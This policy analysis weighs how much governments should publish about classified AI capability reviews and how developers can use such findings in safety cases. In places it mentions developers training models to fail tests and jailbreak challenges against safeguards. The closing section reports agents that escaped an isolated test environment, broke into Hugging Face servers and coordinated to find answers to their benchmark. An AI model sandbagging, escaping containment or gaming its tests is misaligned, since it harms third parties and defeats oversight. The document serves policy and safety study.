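The main reason for secrecy is that tasks built from unrepaired flaws or copies of government networks would help attackers. Even a list of tasks without answers would reveal which weaknesses the agency knows about, and someone could work out from the omissions which ones it doesn't know about.

An incident in June shows how sensitive such results can be. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One (2026) reports that an American official later told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an exercise to test the security of internal networks. In either case, the test records would be useful to an attacker.

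Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train for the test. A high score brings extra scrutiny and possibly a month's delay, so a developer has a reason to want a low score, unlike on most benchmarks. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail or refuse them while leaving its other hacking skills intact, so a model that was still useful to criminals would look harmless to the NSA.

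Both arguments are strong, but they mainly support keeping the tasks secret. Secrecy about the threshold is harder to defend. If a developer knows that a model becomes covered when it solves 60% of the tasks, it can't do much with that number without knowing the tasks. It could build an imitation of the test and aim for 55%, but the imitation would have to be very accurate to help much. Neither argument explains why the government needs to hide when the 30 days begin or which office handles a complaint.

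### The case against a secret threshold

A secret threshold makes it hard for a developer to plan. It may book computing power, sign contracts with customers and announce a launch date, then learn that the government wants to examine the model first. Ropes & Gray notes that companies may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria.

The right to ask during development eases this problem, because a company can approach the government months before launch and perhaps get an early indication. But it has to reveal commercial plans to do so, and an answer about a half-trained model may not hold for the finished one. A company in another country would also have to take its question to a foreign intelligence service.

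The other objection, that outsiders can't tell whether the NSA treats similar models alike, is more serious. Suppose two companies produce equally capable models and the NSA director designates only one of them. There may be a good technical reason, or the director may have favoured a company with better political connections. Customers and rivals couldn't tell which, if they learned of the designation at all. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public will learn neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind any decision.

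This worry is plausible because the NSA is part of the defence department, which has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Nothing in the public record suggests that the agency would let the dispute influence a designation. But if it designated Anthropic's next model and not a similar one from OpenAI, it could not easily prove that it had been fair. Independent evaluations would help outsiders compare the two models, but CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

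### Publishing the trigger and keeping the tests classified

De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some technical details secret. She proposes that it publish the conditions that trigger a review but keep the tests classified. She cites export control as a precedent. For decades the government published the limits for encryption and computer hardware so that companies could work out their obligations, but did not reveal how it assessed the products.

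Encryption limits depended on the length of the key, measured in binary digits, or bits. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number that an attacker may have to try. A 56-bit key has 2^16, or about 65,000, times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. A company could count the bits in its product's key in a moment, without knowing how fast the NSA could break a code.

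Hacking ability has no such simple measure, since a model's score depends on its tools and computing power. A published trigger would have to be one of several imperfect substitutes:

| Possible trigger | When the developer would know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | Only loosely related to hacking ability |
| Score on a public hacking test | During or after training | Developers can train the model to score low |
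| Written description of dangerous abilities | After its own tests | Companies may interpret it differently |

Computing power is the most familiar of these. An earlier federal rule and a Californian bill both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, while the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. De Mooy likes that developers can know the number in advance, but considers it a screen and not a definition of risk. More efficient methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, and final training that uses relatively little computing power can add dangerous skills. A rule based on the computing power used in training would also treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike because they share a model, although one has far stronger safeguards.

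A written description would be closer to what the NSA wants to know. OpenAI already publishes one for the "Critical" level that its Astra model reached, and the government could do the same. An attacker would learn little from it, since it is already widely known that officials worry about models that can break into well-protected systems.

If a government freely allows encryption exports up to a certain key length, foreign codemakers may guess that it can break keys of that length. A precise public threshold for AI could similarly hint at what sort of attack the government thinks its networks can survive.

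The government can largely avoid this by publishing a deliberately low trigger and keeping the exact threshold classified. Any model above the public trigger would go to the NSA for the secret test, and most would turn out not to be covered. Suppose ten models a year exceed the trigger and the NSA designates three. The developers of the other seven would lose some time, but they would have known to allow for it. The NSA should also be able to test models below the trigger, in case a developer has trained one to score low. If it kept finding dangerous models below the trigger, it would know that the trigger was too high.

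This arrangement is better than the current one because a developer could plan its launch without learning anything that would help it cheat. It would do less to address fairness, because outsiders could see which models exceeded the trigger but not why the NSA had designated three of the ten and cleared the rest.

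## Deciding what to publish about a classified review

An agency can keep its test questions secret and still disclose that it tested a model, what it concluded or how it ran the tests. Each extra detail lets outsiders check more, but some details also help people who want to misuse the model.

### Six levels of disclosure

| What the agency publishes | What a reader can check | What an adversary could learn |
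|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even whether a review took place | Nothing |
| That a test took place | Whether the developer confirms it | Which dangers worry the government |
| The verdict | Whether later events contradict it | Which models are worth stealing or bypassing |
| The verdict with its scope, model version and date | Whether it covers the danger in question and the model now on sale | Which dangers nobody tested |
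| The method, without sensitive items | Whether the test was sensible and the scores fit other people's results | Roughly which skills the testers consider important |
| The full result | Everything, if necessary by repeating the test | The questions, the dangerous answers and any unrepaired software flaws |

The NSA currently discloses almost nothing about its programme, so outsiders don't know whether the agency has tested ten models or none.

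Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 system card that the NNSA had tested Claude for nuclear and radiological risks, but not what the agency found. NIST gave a count of more than 40 CAISI evaluations but did not list the models, so the count is less useful to anyone interested in a particular model.

A November report on Chinese AI by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee includes NIST's finding that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu was better at hacking than any other open-weight model released so far. A bank's security team can act on that finding, but can't tell from it how NIST tested the model or how far ahead it was.

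Neither the NNSA nor the NSA is publicly known to have issued a verdict that states its scope, the model version tested and the test date, though this would take only a sentence or two. Suppose the NNSA announced that in March 2027 it had tested the release version of Heron, an imaginary model, with its safeguards off. Suppose it added that the tests covered nuclear weapons design but not smuggling, and found no material uplift over public sources. That statement contains no weapons physics. A customer could see that it doesn't cover smuggling or a version released in June. An attacker could see this too, but would still have to find out whether Heron could help plan a smuggling operation.

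Even when a test of dangerous abilities is unclassified, its publishers rarely disclose all of it. They often describe the method and withhold the sensitive items. Scale AI did this with its chemistry benchmark DualChem, mainly to stop developers from training models on the questions, a company executive told FedScoop.

For most classified reviews, the best default seems to be publishing the verdict with the review's scope, the model version and the date. This is far more useful than the verdict alone and reveals little more. The main exception is a finding that a model already on sale is dangerous, which the agency may need to withhold until the developer has fixed the problem.

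The agency should decide how much to publish before it knows the result of the review. If it normally announces when a review finds no problems, and then says nothing about a new model, people will guess that the review found one.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

By 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and reprinted in Hindustan Times. CAISI continued testing models internally.

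The stated reason is weak. The order called for a classified hacking benchmark, but CAISI's reports also covered mathematics, science and programming. Officials might have needed a short pause to check that the reports didn't reveal parts of the new benchmark, but the deadline for building it passed on 1 August, and CAISI has not resumed regular reports.

Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

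The same story reports that White House officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the order. If so, the page's disappearance that month was not routine website maintenance.

OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, defended the centre. The company discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for it to have more money and responsibilities. OpenAI had its own reasons to prefer CAISI to an intelligence agency, since CAISI was a familiar civilian tester with no power over releases. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) called the halt censorship of a civilian body whose mission is to work in public.

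In a letter dated 3 August, five Democratic senators gave six officials 30 days to describe how the government decides to restrict a model (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked which agencies evaluate the risk, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could contest a decision. They requested an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

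Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports and removing the page about the agreements. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study both and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". Withholding these findings is harder to defend than withholding hacking results, because knowing which political questions a chatbot avoids doesn't help anyone break into a network.

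The Associated Press was slightly too sweeping when it reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. CAISI published a joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute in July, and DualChem came out in October. Both had an outside partner, which may have made them easier to publish, though two cases are too few to be sure. According to the AP, the White House had not answered specific questions about the centre's publishing.

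### What readers lost

On 1 May 2026, about five weeks before news of the halt, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and listed its scores beside those of three named American models. For example, on a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 46% and DeepSeek's model scored 32%. CAISI noted that it had estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the challenges.

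CAISI also explained how it combined the benchmarks into one measure. It treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises as ability increases. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then put ability on a points scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek's model had 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time.

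Readers could use the report to check a company's claims. DeepSeek's figures suggested that its model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, the model performed more like GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look bad. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set the model up properly.

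The July report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was more limited. It covered Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks that Carnegie Mellon University built from flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. The report groups these models together without naming them, whereas the May report gave a separate score for each.

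The halt cost the public less information about unreleased American models, because CAISI had published little about them.

### How Britain publishes its hacking results

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also works closely with security bodies, but it still publishes named models' results on hacking tests. AISI is a partner of the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

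One of the institute's main tests is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute normally gives the model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

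| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 |
| A later version of Mythos | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 |

Digital Today reported the GPT-5.5 result. It added that no model had then succeeded at a second simulation, an attack on industrial control systems.

The institute publishes the number of attempts, so readers can see how uncertain the comparison is. Together, the two versions of Mythos succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, the earlier version would still get three or fewer of those nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. The institute also reports how far models get when they fail. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5.

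The simulation is easier than a real attack. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It was also built with a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had initial access.

The joint report gives the size of the network but withholds the flaws planted in it, the individual steps and the records of what the models did. These omissions keep criminals from using the report as a guide, but readers also can't repeat the test or check the records for scoring errors.

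The institute can publish this much because the network is invented, so a score reveals nothing about any government's defences. The NSA could likewise publish scores on an invented network and classify its tests on copies of real ones. A classified test would add most by showing whether a model could beat a well-defended military network, which the public scores would not show.

Even careful publication can help criminals. On 23 July, the two institutes announced that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model within four days. The warning probably helped defenders more than criminals, because a criminal could have discovered the weak safeguards by asking Kimi K3 for help, whereas few hospitals would have tested the model themselves.

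The British institute doesn't seem to have lost its general access to American models by publishing, though it didn't get access to some of them. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found.

### Objections to secrecy and the replies

Errors are more likely to go unnoticed when few people can see the work. In its DeepSeek report, CAISI said its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, tended to be lower than other testers' scores. It suggested differences in prompts, software and token limits were responsible. Outsiders could find the same discrepancy by comparing published scores. When only one agency has a test, there are no other scores to compare, so poor elicitation is much harder to notice.

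A second cleared team could repeat the work, which would catch many mistakes in setting up the model. It would be less likely to catch a mistaken assumption both teams shared, such as one about which kinds of attack matter. Executive Order 14409 does not require a second test.

Researchers also can't build on results they never see. Senator Budd, a Republican, argued in his June letter that CAISI's public findings help later researchers and that its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models lets businesses avoid unsafe products. In May CAISI had promised fuller descriptions of its statistical method and of PortBench, its private programming test, neither of which would have helped an attacker much.

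The usual reply is that developers would train their models on a published test. That is a good reason to withhold the questions, but not the scores or the scoring method. Hickok acknowledges the security reason for classifying the benchmark, but objects that classification also keeps the results from many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure, who are some of the people the order is supposed to help.

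Another objection is economic. The five senators argue that customers may turn to Chinese models if they think a "black-box" process could cut off American ones at any moment. They point out that a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The price may have risen for other reasons, and export controls, not a classified test, caused the suspension. But a company choosing a model for payroll or hospital records needs to know the model will still be available next month.

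The broadest objection is that people have to take a model's safety on trust. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions this important to the public "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

Semafor agrees that secret tests do not inspire confidence, and that nobody would accept them for medicines or cars, but says that no reliable AI safety test exists yet for the government to hide. It argues that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on hacking abilities that it might want for attack or defence and would keep private anyway. It compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to become safe.

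Semafor is probably right about the main use of the NSA's reviews, and its account is a good reason to keep some findings secret for a while. It also means nobody should present a completed review as proof that a model is safe. The comparison with aircraft is less helpful to the case for secrecy, since flying became safer partly because engineers heard about crashes and learned from them.

### Summaries, briefings and later release

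An agency can publish a summary and put the secrets in a classified annex. In November, after receiving classified briefings, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner published their findings and recommendations in a report of about 50 pages, with a separate classified annex. A classified review of a model could follow the same pattern, with the verdict and its scope in the public part.

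A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, if two of five reviewers thought a model gave serious help, "the review did not find serious uplift" might still accurately describe the majority view. A cleared person from outside the agency could read both the classified review and the summary and confirm publicly that the summary was fair. Hickok notes that Executive Order 14409 does not require unclassified summaries even for Congress.

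Reports to legislators with access to secret information would let someone outside the executive branch ask difficult questions. But those legislators can't explain the evidence to voters, and few are experts in testing AI. When an official disputed Senator Warner's account of the NSA's work with Mythos, for example, the public could not see the records that would settle the dispute. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has more time to compare many reviews, but Hickok points out that the order gives it no role.

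Freedom of information requests have had some success. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested records about the White House's unpublished testing framework and then sued. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government produced 132 pages and describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The framework is not classified, however. The law lets agencies refuse requests for properly classified material, so this route is less likely to work for the benchmark.

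Later declassification suits AI better than many other subjects because models go out of date quickly. President Obama's 2009 order tells officials to choose a date or event for declassification where they can. Otherwise the normal limit is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. Ten years is much too long for most hacking results. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. By then, hiding Mythos Preview's general level of skill would have protected very little.

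Officials could instead release findings after specific events. They could publish a score once anyone can download an equally capable model, and describe a task once the software company has fixed the flaw that the task exploits. This would not work for the NNSA's most sensitive findings, because the ordinary time limits on classification don't apply to Restricted Data, and a correct answer about bomb design remains dangerous after a newer model comes out.

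### What the law lets developers leave out

Developers also have legal duties to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. When a large developer releases such a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

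The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the complete version for five years.

A developer could therefore leave an NNSA verdict out of its published report but would normally have to disclose that something was missing. The developer is the first to judge what national security requires, so it could use the exception too freely. The complete version it keeps is also limited to the information it has. In May 2025 Anthropic had only summary figures and guidance from the NNSA, so its complete version could not have contained the full nuclear findings.

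The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires more disclosure to regulators than to the public. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, and may remove information only where national security laws that apply to them require it. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards.

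The European exception for regulators is narrower than California's, because a developer can withhold information only if a law forbids disclosure and can't rely on its own view of what national security requires. The difference is small for classified findings, since American law forbids a developer to hand them over. An official in Brussels could read a full account of a model's biology tests but not the nuclear results, which only the American government could provide.

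## Using a classified finding in a safety case

A developer that can't show outsiders the results of its model's nuclear-risk tests still has to justify releasing the model. A safety case lays out that justification so that others can check each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A classified finding can supply some of the evidence. But if the agency doesn't tell the developer the finding's scope or the reasoning behind it, the developer has to guess at both.

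### The structure of a misuse case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a full case for an imaginary AI assistant. Their top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of some kind of large-scale harm above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route, such as making a certain weapon.
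- The safeguards keep the risk from that route below the threshold.
- The developer will keep the safeguards working for as long as people use the assistant.

A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a real example of this kind of argument, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic aimed to identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It did not set a numerical threshold because it thought nobody could yet reliably quantify the risk of catastrophe.

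Together, the two documents suggest four sub-claims, each with a place for classified evidence:

| Sub-claim | Published kinds of evidence | Possible classified evidence | Who could not inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model could help an attacker do without safeguards | Experts' assessment of test results | NNSA verdict on nuclear uplift, or NSA hacking score | The developer's uncleared staff and outside critics |
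| Safeguards: bypassing them takes most attackers too long | Attempts by hired testers and the public | NNSA risk indicators and corrections to the nuclear classifier's labels | Outside critics, though Anthropic received the indicators |
| Access: only vetted customers can avoid the classifiers, and thieves can't easily take the weights | Vetting rules and security controls | Intelligence about groups trying to steal models | The staff who vet customers |
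| Response: the developer repairs a new bypass before an attacker can make full use of it | Timed repairs and rewards for reporting flaws | A warning that somebody already has a bypass | The engineers who have to repair it |

Outsiders can examine much of the evidence on safeguards. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get past its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic estimates that each of them needed at least 33 hours. Critics can object, as Anthropic does, that the challenge tested earlier classifiers and that the deployed ones may be weaker.

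The capability claim is harder to check. Clymer and colleagues support theirs only with experts' assessment of the test results. For Claude's nuclear abilities, the experts worked for the NNSA, and even Anthropic could not examine their evidence.

The capability verdict determines what kind of safety case the developer needs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous, from a control case, in which the developer argues that safeguards keep a dangerous model contained. A verdict of "no concern" from the NNSA would support an inability case, while a verdict of "concern" would require a control case like the one Clymer and colleagues wrote.

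*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer could argue that its model lacks dangerous hacking capabilities. The developer would describe how an attack might happen, choose test tasks that stand in for the attack, define the test conditions and report the results. A developer may learn only the final outcome from an NSA designation. It learns even less from the absence of a designation, since the NSA may never have tested the model.

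*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the hacking template for supporting one claim, that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with evidence but no argument. An engineer who can read the evidence may be able to reconstruct the missing argument, but if the finding is classified, the engineer has neither the evidence nor the argument.

### What a bare verdict leaves out of a risk estimate

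Clymer and colleagues also give a formula for estimating risk, and it shows how much information a developer needs from the capability tests. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempted attacks per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates R with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

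Safeguards reduce the risk by wasting attackers' time. Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to get 100 useful answers from an unprotected model, and bypassing the safeguards takes another 30 days. On day 40 the attacker has the same chance of success they would have had on day 10 without the safeguards, and many attackers will have given up by then.

The developer can measure the 30 days itself. But for nuclear weapons, it needs the NNSA to estimate the chance of success with an unprotected model, and "no concern" isn't a number it can put into the formula. The developer could assume that the model doesn't improve an attacker's chances, but then the added risk comes out as zero before anyone has tested a safeguard.

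An agency could solve this by doing that part of the calculation in secret and giving the developer a cautious upper limit. For example, the NNSA might conclude that three months' use of the model raises a novice group's chance of success by at most one percentage point. That would tell an attacker very little about weapons design. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and a cautious limit also reflects that uncertainty better than a precise estimate would.

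The developer needs a similar figure to decide how quickly it must repair a bypass. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a bypass suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month repair deadline was short enough. If a classified review found that attackers could get everything they needed in a few days, a month would be too long, but the engineers setting the deadline might never learn of the finding.

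### The minimum record

A developer can use a classified finding properly only if it comes with nine pieces of information. The entries below are for Heron, an imaginary model.

| Item | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does Heron help design a nuclear weapon, compared with public sources and other models? | The developer may cite the verdict against smuggling, which nobody tested |
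| Threat actor assumed | A small group with science degrees but no weapons experience | A verdict about experts may stand in for one about novices |
| Model version | Release version, identified by a hash of its weights | The verdict may describe a weaker model |
| Safeguards on or off | Refusals and classifiers off; monitoring and isolation on | The developer may count the same safeguards twice |
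| Elicitation effort | Four weapons specialists and two AI engineers for 15 days | Nobody can tell a weak model from a weak test |
| Result | No serious uplift; one specialist disagreed | The case can cite only the fact that a test took place |
| Limits | No test of radiological weapons or theft of material | Untested routes look safe |
| Expiry conditions | 1 March 2028, further training, or relevant new intelligence | The developer may rely on the verdict for years |
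| Who answers challenges | A named NNSA office, within 30 days | Nobody has to respond to a good objection |

The question has to include a baseline for testers to compare the model with. Anthropic measured added harm against the kinds of tools available in 2023. An agency that compared Claude with the best rival model of the day could find less uplift from the same answers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends choosing an appropriate base case before deciding whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial.

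Without the entry on safeguards, a developer could easily count their effect twice. Suppose the NNSA tests Heron with its classifiers on and reports a low risk. The developer assumes the classifiers were off, notes that they block 95% of dangerous requests, and divides the risk by 20. The developer's estimate is then 20 times too low, because the classifiers had already reduced the risk the NNSA measured.

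Expiry conditions should include events as well as a date. Anthropic promised to reassess its safeguards at least once a year, and to reconsider them before releasing a significantly different model, putting an existing one into a new kind of product, or offering a new form of access that might weaken them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that threats can change even when a model's abilities don't, for instance when someone writes better software to use with it. When a finding is classified, the agency may be the only one to learn of such a change, so it should have a duty to withdraw the verdict, even if it can't explain why.

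The last item is easy to overlook because it describes an office rather than the test. If a physicist outside the government argues that the reviewers chose an unrealistic attacker, the developer can't reply because it doesn't know why they chose that attacker. An NNSA official who does know could at least confirm that the reviewers considered the objection, or reopen the review if they hadn't.

Little of this record needs to be secret. The agency could put sensitive details of the attacker and the elicitation in a classified version and let all of the developer's staff read the rest.

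### How much reassurance a verdict gives

The most useful number an agency could add to the record is the review's detection rate, the share of dangerous models that it correctly identifies. Suppose that, before the review, a model has a 10% chance of giving serious uplift. Suppose also that the review has a 10% false-alarm rate, meaning that it wrongly raises concern about one in ten harmless models. After a verdict of "no concern", the chance that the model is dangerous is

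P = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where *p* is the starting chance, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. It is easier to follow with 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless:

| Detection rate | Dangerous models cleared | Harmless models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
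|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| 80% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 95% | 5 | 810 | 0.6% |

The verdict is the same in all three rows, but the remaining risk varies nearly tenfold. If the safety case allows up to a 1% chance of serious uplift, a clean result is good enough only in the last row. A developer that doesn't know the detection rate can't tell which row applies.

The false-alarm rate matters much more when the verdict is "concern". With the same starting figures, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 36%, 47% or 51%, depending on the detection rate. A warning would therefore be wrong about half the time or more. If the false-alarm rate were 1% and the detection rate 80%, the chance would rise to 90%. An agency should therefore disclose both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

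Agencies may not know their own detection rates, but they could estimate them by planting dangerous models among the ordinary ones. Staff with security clearances could give some models access to sensitive material in a secure facility, then test whether reviewers could identify those models without being told which they were. Twenty successes in 20 trials would still be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 86%, and the chance that a model that passed review was dangerous could then be about 1.7%. Real models might also be dangerous in subtler ways than the planted ones.

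The 10% starting chance is a guess. Another expert might start from 30%, and would still put the chance that a cleared model is dangerous at almost 9% if the review had an 80% detection rate. This is a reason for agencies to disclose the review's error rates instead of a single final probability, so that people who disagree about the starting chance can do their own calculation.

### Safeguards shared between weapon types

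A safety case may be unsound even if the agencies' findings are accurate, because each agency reviews its own field while a model's safeguards often protect against several dangers at once. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from the classifiers that usually restrict its models' output. It lists abuse of this exemption, perhaps by someone who steals a customer's access key, as one of seven ways an attacker might get help. It thinks such abuse is unlikely, but a failure in customer vetting could affect more than one field.

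Suppose reviews of five fields each find a 1% chance per year that attackers will get past that field's safeguards. If the failures were independent, the chance of all five in the same year would be 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. But if all five fields depend on the same vetting process, the chance could be close to 1%. A developer that assumes independence could therefore badly underestimate the risk of all five failing together, even if each review is right about its own field.

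A safety case can also rely on evidence about the wrong type of weapon. Anthropic's report covers four types, but the public challenge used chemistry questions and its automated pre-release tests used biology questions. Neither shows how well the classifiers would recognise a question about nuclear weapons. The later nuclear classifier partly fills this gap.

Separate reviews may also miss dangers that combine two abilities. A group might use a model's hacking ability to steal a laboratory's data and its scientific ability to interpret the data. The biology reviewers might assume that the group has no such data, and the hacking reviewers might not know why the data matter. For this kind of reason, Raman and colleagues recommend testing how abilities interact.

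### Updates and side effects

Safety engineers expect to revise a safety case throughout a system's life. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that become a bureaucratic exercise in approving a decision. A classified finding can easily reduce a safety case to paper safety, because the developer can keep citing the finding but can't check whether it still applies.

The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' case retrains its assistant and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. The record should distinguish between kinds of update, because a classified finding that any change made invalid would last only a day. A new classifier affects a finding about how well the classifiers work, but not one about what the model can do without them. Training that changes the model could affect both, so the developer should at least repeat some unclassified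 tests and ask the agency whether a large change in the scores calls for a new review.

Fixing one problem can create another. Anthropic tested retraining its classifiers on variations of known attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But on a set of advanced biology questions, the share of harmless material the classifiers wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A security agency that looked only at attacks would see a clear improvement, even though the model had become less useful to a hospital researcher. Anthropic thought that adding harmless examples to the training data would probably fix the overblocking, but someone still has to weigh the two effects, and an agency responsible only for weapons has little reason to.

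Testing for a danger can be dangerous too. In July 2026, removing safeguards for a test contributed to a serious incident at OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. The models were running on isolated computers as agents, which are programs that carry out many steps by themselves. They got out through previously unknown flaws in the service that supplied their software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

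The agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's technical report found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

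No malicious user was involved. OpenAI described the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

A perfect misuse case would not have prevented this, because nobody tricked the models into answering a forbidden question, opened a false account or stole the weights. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues dismiss one kind of unpredictable behaviour partly because "the AI assistant cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously". That was reasonable for a 2025 example about novices making a weapon, but a developer could not simply assume it for a strong hacking model in 2026.

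A safety case about public release might not have covered the main model, since OpenAI never intended to release it. The company's governance framework from that May applied its risk assessments to released models but only some internal uses. Feakins and colleagues had objected in March to safety cases that begin at deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers make throughout its design, not because it hasn't crashed in tests.

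An NSA finding that the model was good at hacking would still have been useful, especially to the engineers designing its isolated environment. The same ability makes a model valuable to criminals and harder to contain. But if the agency labels the finding "misuse" and sends it only to cleared staff who work on misuse, those engineers may not hear about it.

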